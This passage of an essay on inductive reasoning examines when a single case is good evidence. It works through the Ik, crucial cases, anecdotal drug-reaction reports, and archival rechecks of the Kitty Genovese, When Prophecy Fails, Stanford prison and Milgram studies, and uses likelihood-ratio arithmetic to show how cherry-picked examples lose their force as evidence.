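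He also had to deal with a rival explanation, that the Ik may have behaved as they did because they were starving and not because they had a selfish culture. A lasting culture of selfishness should also show when the Ik have enough to eat, so observing them then can separate the two explanations. Heine's visit, only two years after another famine and a cholera epidemic, gave evidence against such a culture. The games of 2016 to 2018 are weaker evidence, because a culture can change in fifty years. The famine explanation also rests on comparing one people at different times, but the anthropologist Robert Dirks gives it some support. He compared many famines and argued that people in extreme hunger lose the physical capacity to cooperate.

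The famine is a serious problem for the claim about human nature, because Turnbull saw at most what human beings may do when they are starving. Townsend and colleagues compare his case with the Irish famine of the 1840s, when some people ate human flesh, and nobody concludes from this that the Irish are cannibals.

But Townsend and colleagues also generalise. They write in their abstract that "Cooperative norms are resilient", a generic claim that rests on the recovery of one people. The Ik case supports the more careful claim in their discussion, that it is possible for conventions of generosity to re-emerge within fifty years.

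### Crucial cases

In 1975 the American political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that a single *crucial case* can test a theory if the researcher chooses it for its difficulty. A theory gains a good deal of support if it holds where it was least likely to, and loses a good deal if it fails where it was most likely to succeed.

The usual illustration is the work of Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who held that every large organisation ends up in the hands of a few leaders. He studied the socialist parties of Europe, above all the German Social Democrats, who were committed to democracy and to equality among their members. An army would not have tested his claim, since generals run armies whether or not he was right. In a book of 1911, he reported that a small leadership controlled even the socialist parties, which gave readers reason to expect the same in organisations less committed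 to democracy.

The strength of the reason depends on how surprising the result would have been if Michels were wrong. Suppose that only one such party in five would then have fallen under the control of a few leaders. The finding is about five times as probable if he was right as if he was wrong. If four parties in five would probably have gone that way regardless, the same finding would be nearly worthless as evidence. The argument therefore depends on a judgement of what was likely beforehand. That judgement is open to dispute here, because the German party's ideals made oligarchy unlikely, but its enormous size made oligarchy likely on Michels's own theory.

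The Ik case fails this test as evidence that humans are naturally selfish. We would expect starving people to act selfishly even if humans are mostly generous, so finding selfishness among the Ik does little to show which kind of species we are. If Turnbull had found them sharing their last food in 1966, that would have been a striking case against natural selfishness.

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg defends this way of using cases in *Five Misunderstandings about Case-Study Research* (2006). One of the misunderstandings is that nobody can generalise from a single case, and that single-case studies therefore contribute nothing to scientific development. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains. The clinic looked for a workplace that followed all the safety rules, rather than drawing a sample of workplaces, because damage there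 would make damage likely at careless workplaces too.

The inference works because the clinic already believed that more exposure to solvents does at least as much harm as less. It can therefore draw conclusions about many workplaces from one, provided it was right about which was safest. Someone can abuse the method by deciding only afterwards that their case was a hard one. The whisky man could say that his crash happened in a friendly little town where nobody would expect looting, but he would need evidence for that.

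The belief Flyvbjerg attacks also contains a bad inference. Even if nobody could generalise from one case, a case could still contribute to science by refuting a generalisation, since one counterexample is enough to show that it does not always hold. The American psychologist Donald Campbell once dismissed studies of single cases, but later made what Flyvbjerg calls a "180-degree turn" and became one of their strongest supporters.

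### First reports of drug reactions

Medicine has a long record of arguments from one or two cases, because doctors write to journals when a patient reacts badly to a new drug. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, checked how the 52 first reports of suspected reactions in four leading medical journals from 1963 had turned out. Five were deliberate studies, and the other 47 were essentially anecdotes. He looked for later confirmation of the doubtful ones in textbooks, databases and government files covering the next eighteen years.

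He judged that 28 of the 47 had been convincing when they appeared. In 14 of these, the kind of reaction left no real doubt about the cause. Some patients collapsed immediately after taking the drug, some reacted at the spot where it was applied, and others had a reaction doctors already knew from another form of the same drug. The other 14 had further evidence in their favour. In eight, the reaction followed from what was already known about the drug or its chemical relatives. In one, the same rare kidney disorder had appeared in five patients who had all taken degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic. Five had evidence from *rechallenge*, in which the patient took the drug again and the reaction came back. Rechallenge allows the comparison that a causal claim needs, between the same patient on the drug, off it and on it again.

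The remaining 19 reports had no such support and rested on little more than one event following another. Only seven of them, about one in three, were confirmed by 1982. Overall, 35 of the 47 anecdotes, about three in four, were right so far as Venning could tell.

The number of patients does not explain the difference very well. Of the 28 convincing reports, 15 concerned a single patient and three concerned two. Nine of the 12 that nobody confirmed also concerned a single patient, but one of the others described five people who developed cancer after taking hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure. Cancer is common, and some patients on any drug will get it. Venning found those five cases less convincing than that of one person who became short-sighted on tetracycline, because that report was supported by rechallenge.

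This counts against the rule in the Palomar College text that any inductive argument from one or two instances is a hasty generalisation. The rule already fails for stirred soup, and it would class 18 of the 28 convincing reports as hasty. A defender might reply, correctly, that the doctors weren't arguing from one instance, since they also relied on pharmacology and on years of seeing patients who did not react that way. But then a reader can't tell whether an argument is hasty by counting instances, because the count leaves out everything else the arguer knows.

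Even the convincing reports supported only the claim that this drug can cause this reaction, and none showed how often it does. A doctor who wrote that tetracycline makes people short-sighted would have claimed more than the evidence supported, as Turnbull did.

Venning's figures are limited because he alone judged, with eighteen years of hindsight, which reports should have convinced people in 1963, and he searched for later confirmation only where he still had doubts. He thought somebody should try his criteria on a larger set of reports. Reactions that were never confirmed are not necessarily false, since some may be real but very rare, and often nobody looks for confirmation. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, could not find a detailed follow-up study of any of 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by searching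 databases of reported side effects for unusually frequent pairings of drug and symptom.

### Slothful induction

Someone who has learned to distrust single cases can make the opposite mistake and reject a conclusion that the evidence supports well. Logicians call this *slothful induction*. A landlord commits it if his last eleven lodgers all left within a month, each complaining about his trombone playing, and he concludes that the lodgers were difficult.

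Dismissing every anecdote would be harmful in medicine. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced how doctors discovered 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal reports. An authority that ignored such reports would have missed nearly all the early warnings.

A reader can reasonably think a claim unproved and still think it urgent to check. One of the 19 unconvincing reports from 1963 linked oral contraceptives to heart attacks. Heart attacks are common enough that a reader was right to suspend judgement. The suspicion proved correct, but researchers took seven years to verify the link, and it was 13 years before doctors generally accepted it. Venning advises starting to check such claims promptly when the suspected harm is serious.

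People can fall into slothful induction by judging a claim by a higher rung than the one its speaker chose. If the man at dinner says only that strangers can behave badly at an accident, one crash is enough to prove it, so "That's just one crash" is no objection. People can also fall into it by demanding evidence from every case in the class, which by Hamblin's difficulty nobody can supply. A guest makes the landlord's mistake if he hears that strangers stopped to help at 900 of 1,000 fairly chosen accidents and still replies that nobody can say what people usually do.

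## Checking that the case happened as it is told

One case can prove that something is possible, but only if it happened. The man at dinner saw the overturned lorry himself, but a guest who repeats his story a month later may turn the ten minutes into two and the broken wrist into a broken back. The best-known cases about human nature have usually been retold by many more people.

To check a case, a reader goes back to the earliest records, preferably ones made before anybody had a use for the story. For the crash, these might be the police log, the hospital's note of the injury and the driver's statement to his insurer. The reader then splits the story into separate facts and compares each with the records. The crash story has four: strangers took the bottles, the driver was hurt, the strangers could see that he was hurt, and none of them helped. A story can be right about most of its facts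 and wrong about the one that matters. If the driver was sitting out of sight on the far side of the lorry, the motorists still stole the bottles, but they did not ignore an injured man.

It also helps to know who gave the account its present form and what they wanted it to illustrate. Someone with a point to make can mislead without lying by leaving out details that get in the way, and people who repeat the account never hear of those details. Clausewitz thought an invented case could be enough to explain an idea, but readers have taken the three cases below as proof, so it matters whether they happened.

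### The thirty-eight witnesses

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley attacked Kitty Genovese near her home in Kew Gardens, Queens, New York, then sexually assaulted and killed her. Two weeks later, *The New York Times* ran a front-page article by Martin Gansberg. He wrote that 38 respectable citizens had watched for more than half an hour while a killer stabbed a woman in three separate attacks, and that nobody telephoned the police until she was dead. His editor, A. M. Rosenthal, had assigned the story after the city's police commissioner told him the number of witnesses over lunch. Rosenthal turned the story into a short book the same year.

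*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compared this account with the transcript of Moseley's trial, other legal documents and research by Joseph De May, a lawyer and local historian.

| Gansberg's account | What the records and later testimony support |
|---|---|
| 38 people watched | Five residents overlooking the street testified, and three had seen Genovese and Moseley together. Nobody has produced a list of 38 |
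| They watched for over half an hour | The two were in the eyewitnesses' view for a few moments |
| There were three attacks | There were two, and the second took place in a stairwell where only one known witness could see it |
| Nobody called the police during the attacks | Residents later said that people had called after the first attack |
| She was dead before anyone called | She was alive when the police arrived |

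None of the three eyewitnesses at the trial reported seeing a stabbing. Irene Frost saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Andre Picq saw a man bending over a woman and beating her. Robert Mozer saw a man and a woman kneeling outside a bookshop and shouted, scaring Moseley off. Genovese then got up and walked slowly round the corner of the building, out of their sight, towards her own entrance. A neighbour at a window may have thought the trouble was over, but Moseley found her again in the stairwell.

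The evidence does not clear the neighbours. Charles Skoller, an assistant district attorney at the time, said that his office had found only about half a dozen people who saw what was going on and could be useful in court. But he believed that many people had heard the screams, possibly more than 38. He said the prosecutors had kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" might distract the jury. The reports of early calls to the police are weak too. One comes from a former police officer, who was 15 at the time of the murder and swore in an affidavit some forty years later that his father had called. Manning and colleagues accept that such late recollections cannot settle whether anybody did. Their conclusion that the evidence does not support the story does not imply that the neighbours behaved well.

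Gansberg's opening paragraph should have made readers suspicious. He wrote that the neighbours' voices and bedroom lights had twice interrupted the killer and frightened him off, so at least some neighbours had done something. Later writers repeated this detail but still told the story as one in which nobody acted.

Manning and colleagues looked at ten of the most popular undergraduate textbooks of social psychology and found the story of Genovese's death in all of them. Every one gave the impression that Genovese died in the street, where others could see. Almost all said that 38 witnesses watched from their windows, and all said that nobody intervened or called the police before she died. In one, the neighbours stayed at their windows "in fascination" for the full thirty minutes. A reader who compared the textbooks would have found that they agreed, but this was not independent confirmation,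 because they all relied on the same newspaper article.

The story was in those books because of the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. It prompted them to run experiments on why people fail to help, and they found that a person is less likely to act when others are present, a result now called the *bystander effect*. When a review in *The New Yorker* questioned the story in 2014, Latané replied that the number of witnesses was a small "t" truth, according to Macmillan Learning's *The "Myth" of Kitty Genovese?* (2014). He cared about the principle that people become less likely to act as their number grows.

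Latané's experiments do not depend on the newspaper's count, as he says, but the count matters a good deal when the story is used to show the principle at work. If very few people understood what was happening, the presence of a crowd is not needed to explain their silence. Carl Ross, the one known witness to the stairwell attack, phoned a neighbour, Sophie Farrar, who, according to Skoller, called the police at once and ran to Genovese's side.

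Manning and colleagues argue that the story also led psychologists to think that groups stop people from helping, and to neglect the ways a group might make helping easier. Darley himself published an experiment in 1973 in which people who could communicate did not show the bystander effect, but few researchers followed it up.

### The Martin group and *When Prophecy Fails*

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a suburb of Chicago, said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December, and that flying saucers would collect her followers before it came. The social psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter read about her in a newspaper and joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

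Festinger and his colleagues wanted to see what committed people do when events refute a belief. Festinger was developing the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and reduce the discomfort by changing whichever thought is easiest to change. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot get it back by admitting he was wrong. He may find it easier to explain the failure away and then win converts, since every convert makes the belief easier to keep. The researchers expected this only if the believers were firmly convinced, had done something hard to undo, held a belief specific enough for events to refute, could not deny the refutation, and had other believers to support them.

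*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group did little recruiting before the predicted date and turned reporters away. According to the book, no saucer came, and early on the morning of the 21st Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided the press then rang newspapers to announce this "Christmas message".

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) consulted the researchers' own notes, in a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and the flying-saucer magazines of the time.

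He found that the group had done a good deal of recruiting before the prophecy failed. In August 1954 Charles Laughead, a doctor who with his wife Lillian was Martin's most important follower, sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. The researchers wrote that apparently not one had published it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in October. Laughead promised a book of Martin's teachings in the first letter. From April onwards, Martin had recorded messages from space that told her to spread the news. An observer noted her saying that her job until the flood was to gather recruits. Parents and police had objected to her efforts with local children.

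Kelly also compares the book's accounts of two visitors. A salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, and Martin and another member explained the prophecy to him for over an hour. An air force sergeant came on 18 December, and Martin lectured him for more than an hour and a half. The researchers treated the first visit as part of a period of little recruiting and the second as an example of how much effort the group was now making.

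Some of Kelly's other evidence is weaker than he allows. Riecken's note about "a great deal of proselytizing" and Festinger's remark that the recruiting was becoming organised date from 18 and 19 December. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so the researchers could fairly count this activity as a response to disappointment. That reply doesn't work for the letters and messages from April to October. They disprove the claim that the group made only one brief effort to recruit, but not the claim that it tried harder afterwards. Kelly also offers another explanation for the group's sudden friendliness to reporters. He suggests that members were too busy to give interviews while they expected to leave the planet, and that once they had been left behind they wanted to answer the newspapers that had mocked them.

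Later events are harder to reconcile with the book. The group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told the editor of *The Saucerian*, another such magazine, that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin later taught as Sister Thedra for decades, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly reports that none of them contains a defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message.

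Kelly calls this recanting, which seems too strong. Saying that the lifting was spiritual reinterprets the prophecy, which is much what the theory predicts people will do when a prophecy fails. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs interviewed in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have said more about how the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened. Martin and the Laugheads did continue to seek messages from space.

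Kelly answers that belief in flying saucers was common in those circles and did not depend on Martin. The researchers drew the same distinction when they wrote about the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844. They thought the Millerites' prophecy was refuted when Christ did not return, but they did not expect the Millerites to give up Christianity. By that standard, the relevant belief is the one about the flood, and it did not last long, though Kelly accepts that members kept to the Christmas message for some days.

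The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column reposted by the website QOSHE. They point out that Festinger never predicted that believers would always become more fervent, or that their fervour would last for ever. That protects the theory, but the case then supports a much weaker claim. Festinger and his colleagues offered the group as a guide to how lasting religions, including Christianity, began, and a few days of singing carols and phoning newspapers cannot show that.

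The notes also show how much the observers shaped the events. Members took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry, and Martin told him he was a favourite son of God. After the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house, and Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing faith and asked for help. Laughead answered that he had cut all his ties and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken went back in and said his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the Christmas message.

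Nobody can know what Martin would have written if he had stayed at home. Two other observers had already strengthened her faith by turning up, as it seemed to her, from nowhere. One of them, Liz Williams, had invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin treated it as independent confirmation. Williams also faked messages from space for another member. According to The Debrief, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

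One discrepancy is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers wrote in the book that a believer named Mark had charge of a sealed box and refused to open it even to get his own papers, because he was afraid of breaking the seal. They presented this as evidence that belief had survived the failed prophecy. According to the notes Kelly found, Riecken used his supposed authority to examine the box, put a magic "Seal of Protection" on it himself and gave it to Don Salzman, one of the paid observers.

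The story also became neater when it was retold. In 1956 the researchers wrote that, of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, only eight were heavily committed and eighteen could hardly be called members. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed the messages completely. Readers could have noticed the difference since 1957 by comparing the two books.

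Kelly concludes that every major claim in *When Prophecy Fails* is false and that the misrepresentation was deliberate. There is strong evidence that the researchers left out recruiting they knew about and helped bring about the events they described. The evidence about what Martin privately believed in 1955 is weaker. Even so, the group no longer works as an example of people who, without outside influence, began seeking converts after their prophecy failed.

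### The Stanford prison experiment

Kelly lists the Martin case with other famous ones that archival work has challenged, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. His list can't show how often famous studies fail such a check, because researchers tend to open the archives of studies they already doubt. The Stanford prison experiment shows what a check can find when the main events did take place.

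In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues chose 24 young men from about 75 who had answered a newspaper advertisement offering 15 dollars a day. They randomly assigned the men to be prisoners or guards in a mock prison in the basement of Stanford University's psychology building. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, woke them at night and made them do press-ups. Several prisoners broke down, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six of the planned fourteen days. In their 1973 report, he and his colleagues described the guards' aggression as a natural consequence of wearing the uniform and having the power that went with it.

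That explanation works only if the cruelty came from the guards themselves. Zimbardo maintained for years that they had made up their own rules and had not been trained in how to behave. Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed 15 of the participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that 11 of the guards' 17 rules came from a mock prison that students had run in a dormitory three months earlier, as an exercise for one of Zimbardo's classes. David Jaffe, who had led the exercise, became the warden in the Stanford experiment.

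The guards also had instructions. At a meeting before the experiment, Zimbardo told them they could make the prisoners feel bored, frightened and powerless. When one guard held back, Jaffe took him aside and urged him to be tougher. Nobody had told the guards that they were subjects of the experiment, so they could reasonably think their job was to help the researchers get results from the prisoners. Le Texier also found that Zimbardo's team had collected incomplete data, biased towards what it expected to see, and had reported the data selectively.

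The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm had already found a different weakness in 1973, using only the published figures. The researchers estimated that about a third of the guards behaved cruelly. Fromm pointed out that two thirds did not, although the researchers had designed the prison to degrade its inmates. He thought this showed how hard it is to turn people into sadists by putting them in the right situation. The final data covered eleven guards, so the cruel third was three or four men. Anyone who generalises from them to how people behave in uniform has to explain why they are more representative than the other seven or eight.

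Two other psychologists, Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi, tested in 1975 whether the guards could have worked out what the researchers hoped to find. They described the set-up to 150 students who had not heard of the experiment, and 81% guessed the hypothesis. About nine in ten predicted that the guards would be oppressive. Psychologists call the clues that show subjects what behaviour the researcher expects *demand characteristics*.

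The students' predictions do not prove that the guards were acting, because a person can guess what a researcher expects and still behave as he otherwise would. The students may also have predicted oppression because guards really do tend to be oppressive. But guards who wanted to help with a study of brutal prisons would have behaved much as guards corrupted by power would, so their behaviour is poor evidence for either explanation.

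In a 2018 reply to his critics, Zimbardo argued that telling guards to be firm was mild compared with the pressure on guards in real prisons, and that nothing in the archives altered his main conclusion about the power of situations. He called the experiment a cautionary tale about what might happen to any of us, not evidence that guards always or even usually behave as his did.

That is a large retreat from 1973, when Zimbardo and his colleagues wrote that cruelty was a natural consequence of the role. He now claims only that it might happen. The new claim survives the archive findings, because some of the young men did mistreat others, but hardly anyone doubted it before 1971. If Zimbardo's comparison with real prisons is sound, the experiment is an example of what guards may do when people in authority ask them to be harsh, and it no longer shows that the uniform is enough to make them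 cruel. The difference could matter to a court. The Debrief notes that the experiment featured as evidence in the trial of a former guard at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq. A guard who was encouraged from above has a different defence from one changed by the role alone.

### What the claim loses with its example

When a famous case turns out to be false, we should go back to what we believed before we heard it, though people often conclude that the opposite of its lesson must be true. Suppose a guest at the dinner thinks it a toss-up whether strangers mostly put themselves first, and the whisky story raises her confidence to 60%. If she then learns that the man made it up, she should go back to about 50%. His invention is not evidence that strangers are kind, so she has no reason to drop to 40%.

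She might go a little below 50% if she knew that the man had searched for years and this was the best he could find, since true examples should be easy to find if the claim is true. Sometimes checking a story turns it into a well-documented case for the other side. If Kelly is right that the Martin group soon stopped believing in the flood prophecy, the group is an example of people reacting to a failed prophecy as most of us would expect. But the records on Genovese are too thin to make her neighbours an example of anything.

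If an example turns out not to have happened as told, the claim it illustrated should be judged on the remaining evidence. For the bystander effect, there is a lot of it. In Darley and Latané's best-known experiment, published in 1968, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. The other voices were recordings, so each real participant decided alone. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

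*The Bystander-Effect* (2011), by Peter Fischer and colleagues, pooled 105 separate results from such research, with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If 60 people in 100 would help when alone, a reduction of that size would leave about 46. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, an attacker was present or helping carried a physical risk. So the experiments find a weaker effect in the sort of emergency that made it famous, a murder in the street.

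The effect is also easy to confuse with the lesson people draw from the story, that nobody will help you in a crowd. In the seizure experiment, a lone listener helped 85% of the time. If five real listeners had each helped with a probability of 31%, independently of one another, the chance that at least one helped would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The victim would have been about as likely to get help, even though each listener was much less likely to give it. How often somebody steps in during a real street conflict is a separate question, which researchers have studied by counting cases on camera footage.

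The evidence for cognitive dissonance looks less secure, though not because of the Martin group. In most of the experiments, researchers ask participants to do something that conflicts with their views and then measure whether the views change. In *induced compliance* experiments, students write an essay for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. If the theory is right, students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than those who feel they have no choice, because they cannot tell themselves that somebody made them do it.

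Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They based the design on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each of three groups. The replication had about 1,274 in each after exclusions, so chance would move a group's average only about one eleventh as much. Students who wrote against their own view became less hostile to the policy than students who wrote a neutral essay, but stressing that the choice was theirs made no significant difference.

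The Harmon-Joneses object that the students in the low-choice group reported a moderate amount of choice, so they may have felt dissonance too. The replication team reply in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies were presented as support for the theory although their low-choice groups had reported even more freedom. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer had changed their minds more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. People with strong opinions may both feel less free when they write against them and be less willing to give them up.

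The Harmon-Joneses also say that thousands of experiments support the theory. That number is less reassuring than it sounds, at least for the induced-compliance method. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier studies that used it, most with fewer than twenty people per group. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which would have made it harder to adjust the analysis until it gave the result they wanted. The Harmon-Joneses themselves complain that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 paper showed the expected change of attitude. That is a reason to have repeated a better experiment, but also to trust the original less.

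Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested one method. According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, Festinger's original theory was broad, and later researchers made choice a necessary condition for attitude change. The failed prediction is therefore more theirs than Festinger's. He would have expected the shift that the replication did find among everybody who wrote against their own view. So would anyone who thinks that people can talk themselves into things, because a student who spends ten minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may simply find one or two of them good.

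None of this tests what a sect does after the world fails to end. The closest experiment the Harmon-Joneses cite is from 1975. Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who believed it then declared a stronger faith in his divinity. But reading an article is a much smaller commitment than giving up a job and waiting in a garden for a flying saucer, so the record of other groups whose prophecies failed is better evidence.

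## Finding out how the case was chosen

A story can be accurate in every detail and still mislead because of how it was chosen. Suppose the police log confirms everything the man at dinner says about the whisky. His listeners then know that the crash happened and that he picked it out of all the accidents he might have described. How strong the crash is as evidence about people in general depends on the rule he used to pick it, whether or not he is aware of that rule.

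### The event and the telling

A probability always depends on some body of evidence. Given only the whisky crash, it may be 90% probable that strangers usually help themselves first. Given that crash and nine others at which strangers stopped to help, it may be 1%. Both figures can be correct, but a person deciding what to believe should choose between them by the requirement of total evidence, which cherry-pickers break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that people should base their bets on the probability given all the relevant evidence available at the time. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated this requirement in a 1950 book on the foundations of probability. He regarded it as a rule for applying inductive logic, not as part of the logic itself.

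For someone who hears a story, the available evidence includes the fact that this speaker told it. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the difference with a coin that is equally likely to be one of two kinds. One kind lands heads two times in three and the other lands heads one time in three. Somebody flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head that we see for ourselves doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so three heads seem to make it eight to one. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker decided which flips to report. Here are three possible rules:

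| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand and report how they land | 89% |
| Report three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

The speaker says the same words in all three rows. The last figure is so low because a speaker who reports every head would have mentioned any others, so the other seven flips must have been tails.

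The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door, which has nothing behind it, and lets the contestant switch to the third. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. If he would have opened that door whatever was behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses. The contestant sees the same thing in all three cases, and so has to know the host's rule to decide whether to switch.

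### How much a chosen case is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose strangers put themselves first at 60% of accidents if the first hypothesis is true, but at only 5% if the second is. If a listener picks one accident at random and finds looting, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12. If she thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 92% confident of the first.

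Now suppose that the man at dinner knows of K accidents and will tell a looting story if he has one. The listener should then ask how probable it is that he has at least one such story, rather than how probable looting is at a random accident. On the first hypothesis, each accident has a 40% chance of involving no looting, so the chance that none of them does is 0.4ᴷ, and the chance that he has a story is 1 − 0.4ᴷ. On the second hypothesis, the chance that he has one is 1 − 0.95ᴷ. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1 − 0.4ᴷ)/(1 − 0.95ᴷ).

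| Accidents he can choose from (K) | Chance he has a looting story if looting is common | Chance if looting is rare | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that looting is common, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 10 | over 99% | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |

The ratio shrinks because a man with many accidents to choose from will probably have a looting story even if looting is rare. With fifty accidents, he is almost as likely to have one if looting is rare as if it is common, so hearing it should hardly change the listener's mind. The calculation assumes that the accidents are independent and that he always tells a fitting story when he can. If he sometimes tells stories that don't fit, a looting story from him is stronger evidence than the calculation implies, but weaker than a randomly chosen case.

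In the first section's example, the man came upon ten accidents, and strangers helped at nine. A guest who hears only the whisky story, and allows for his ten chances to find one, should raise her probability that looting is common from 50% to about 71%. If he describes all ten accidents, the likelihood ratio becomes 12 × (0.4 ÷ 0.95)⁹, or about 0.005, which is 200 to 1 in favour of looting being rare. The guest who heard one story reasoned correctly from what she had, but hearing about the other nine accidents would have reversed her conclusion.

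More stories help less if the man chooses them too. Six random accidents that all involved looting would favour the first hypothesis by 12⁶, or nearly three million, to one. If he can search fifty accidents for six that involved looting, the ratio falls to about 26 to one, and if he can search 200, it falls to about 1.07 to one.

Sometimes a chosen set of cases is evidence against the claim it was chosen to support. In a comment below his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with each point a committed advocate lists in his favour, then drop sharply when the advocate says "Therefore", because the listener has just learned that there are no more points. Suppose the man keeps a scrapbook of fifty accidents and would read out every looting in it. If he stops after six, the listener can conclude that the other 44 did not involve looting, and six in fifty is 12%, much nearer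 to 5% than to 60%.

Listeners seldom know K, but they can often guess its rough size. A man who describes accidents he has seen himself probably has only a few to choose from. Someone who collects them from newspapers can choose from accidents reported across the country, so K may be in the thousands.

### Milgram's 23 conditions

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are a rare example where we can count the cases a speaker might have shown. In 1961 and 1962 Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer, the "teacher", had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Milgram counted teachers as obedient if they continued to 450 volts, the maximum.

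People who cite Milgram's experiment usually say that about two thirds of the teachers obeyed, but they may mean either of two figures. *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter by Uzelac and Yang, gives 65% for the version Milgram published in 1963, in which the learner banged on the wall. The figure for the best-known version, in which the teacher could hear the learner scream in the next room, is 62.5%. Each version had forty teachers, so the figures differ by one person.

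Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to Milgram's handwritten data sheets. He had run 23 versions of his obedience experiment, with 780 participants. In two of them, a participant who went on to 450 volts was disobeying the experimenter, so Haslam and colleagues left those out. In the other 21, 323 of the 740 participants obeyed, which is 43.6%. The rate in individual versions ran from 0% to 92.5%. A speaker can therefore find a version to support the claim that people will do anything they are told, or the claim that they won't.

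The experimenter's behaviour made the biggest difference. When he left the teachers free to choose the voltage, very few went to the maximum. They also obeyed less when two experimenters disagreed, when fellow teachers refused to go on, when the experimenter was out of the room and when the learner was close by. When the learner was a friend or relative, the obedience rate was less than a quarter of the rate for strangers.

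Haslam and colleagues also looked at ten social psychology textbooks. On average, a book mentioned between seven and eight of the 23 conditions, and nine conditions appeared in none of the books. The omissions do not all favour the famous figure, as they would if the books had cherry-picked to support it. No book mentioned the condition with friends and relatives, in which obedience was low, or one in which the teacher only read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks, in which obedience was very high. Students who read these books would underestimate how much the rate varied, but not necessarily overestimate obedience. Milgram had reported 18 of the conditions in his 1974 book, so he was more open about his data than the researchers at Stanford, who reported theirs selectively.

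Comparing two chosen conditions can be as misleading as showing one. Milgram repeated the experiment in an office in Bridgeport, an industrial town, and 47.5% of the teachers there obeyed. Textbooks often cite the difference between this and the 62.5% at Yale as evidence that people obey more readily in a prestigious setting. But those figures are 19 and 25 people out of 40, and if the setting made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in five. Across the 21 conditions, Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting.

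The 43.6% average should not replace 62.5% as the true rate of human obedience. *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, an article in The Conversation by the same researchers, points out that most of Milgram's participants disobeyed, as 417 of the 740 did. But Milgram designed his conditions to test particular influences, and did not draw them at random from the situations in which people receive orders. If he had run ten more conditions with friends as learners, the average would have fallen, although people in general would have been no more defiant.

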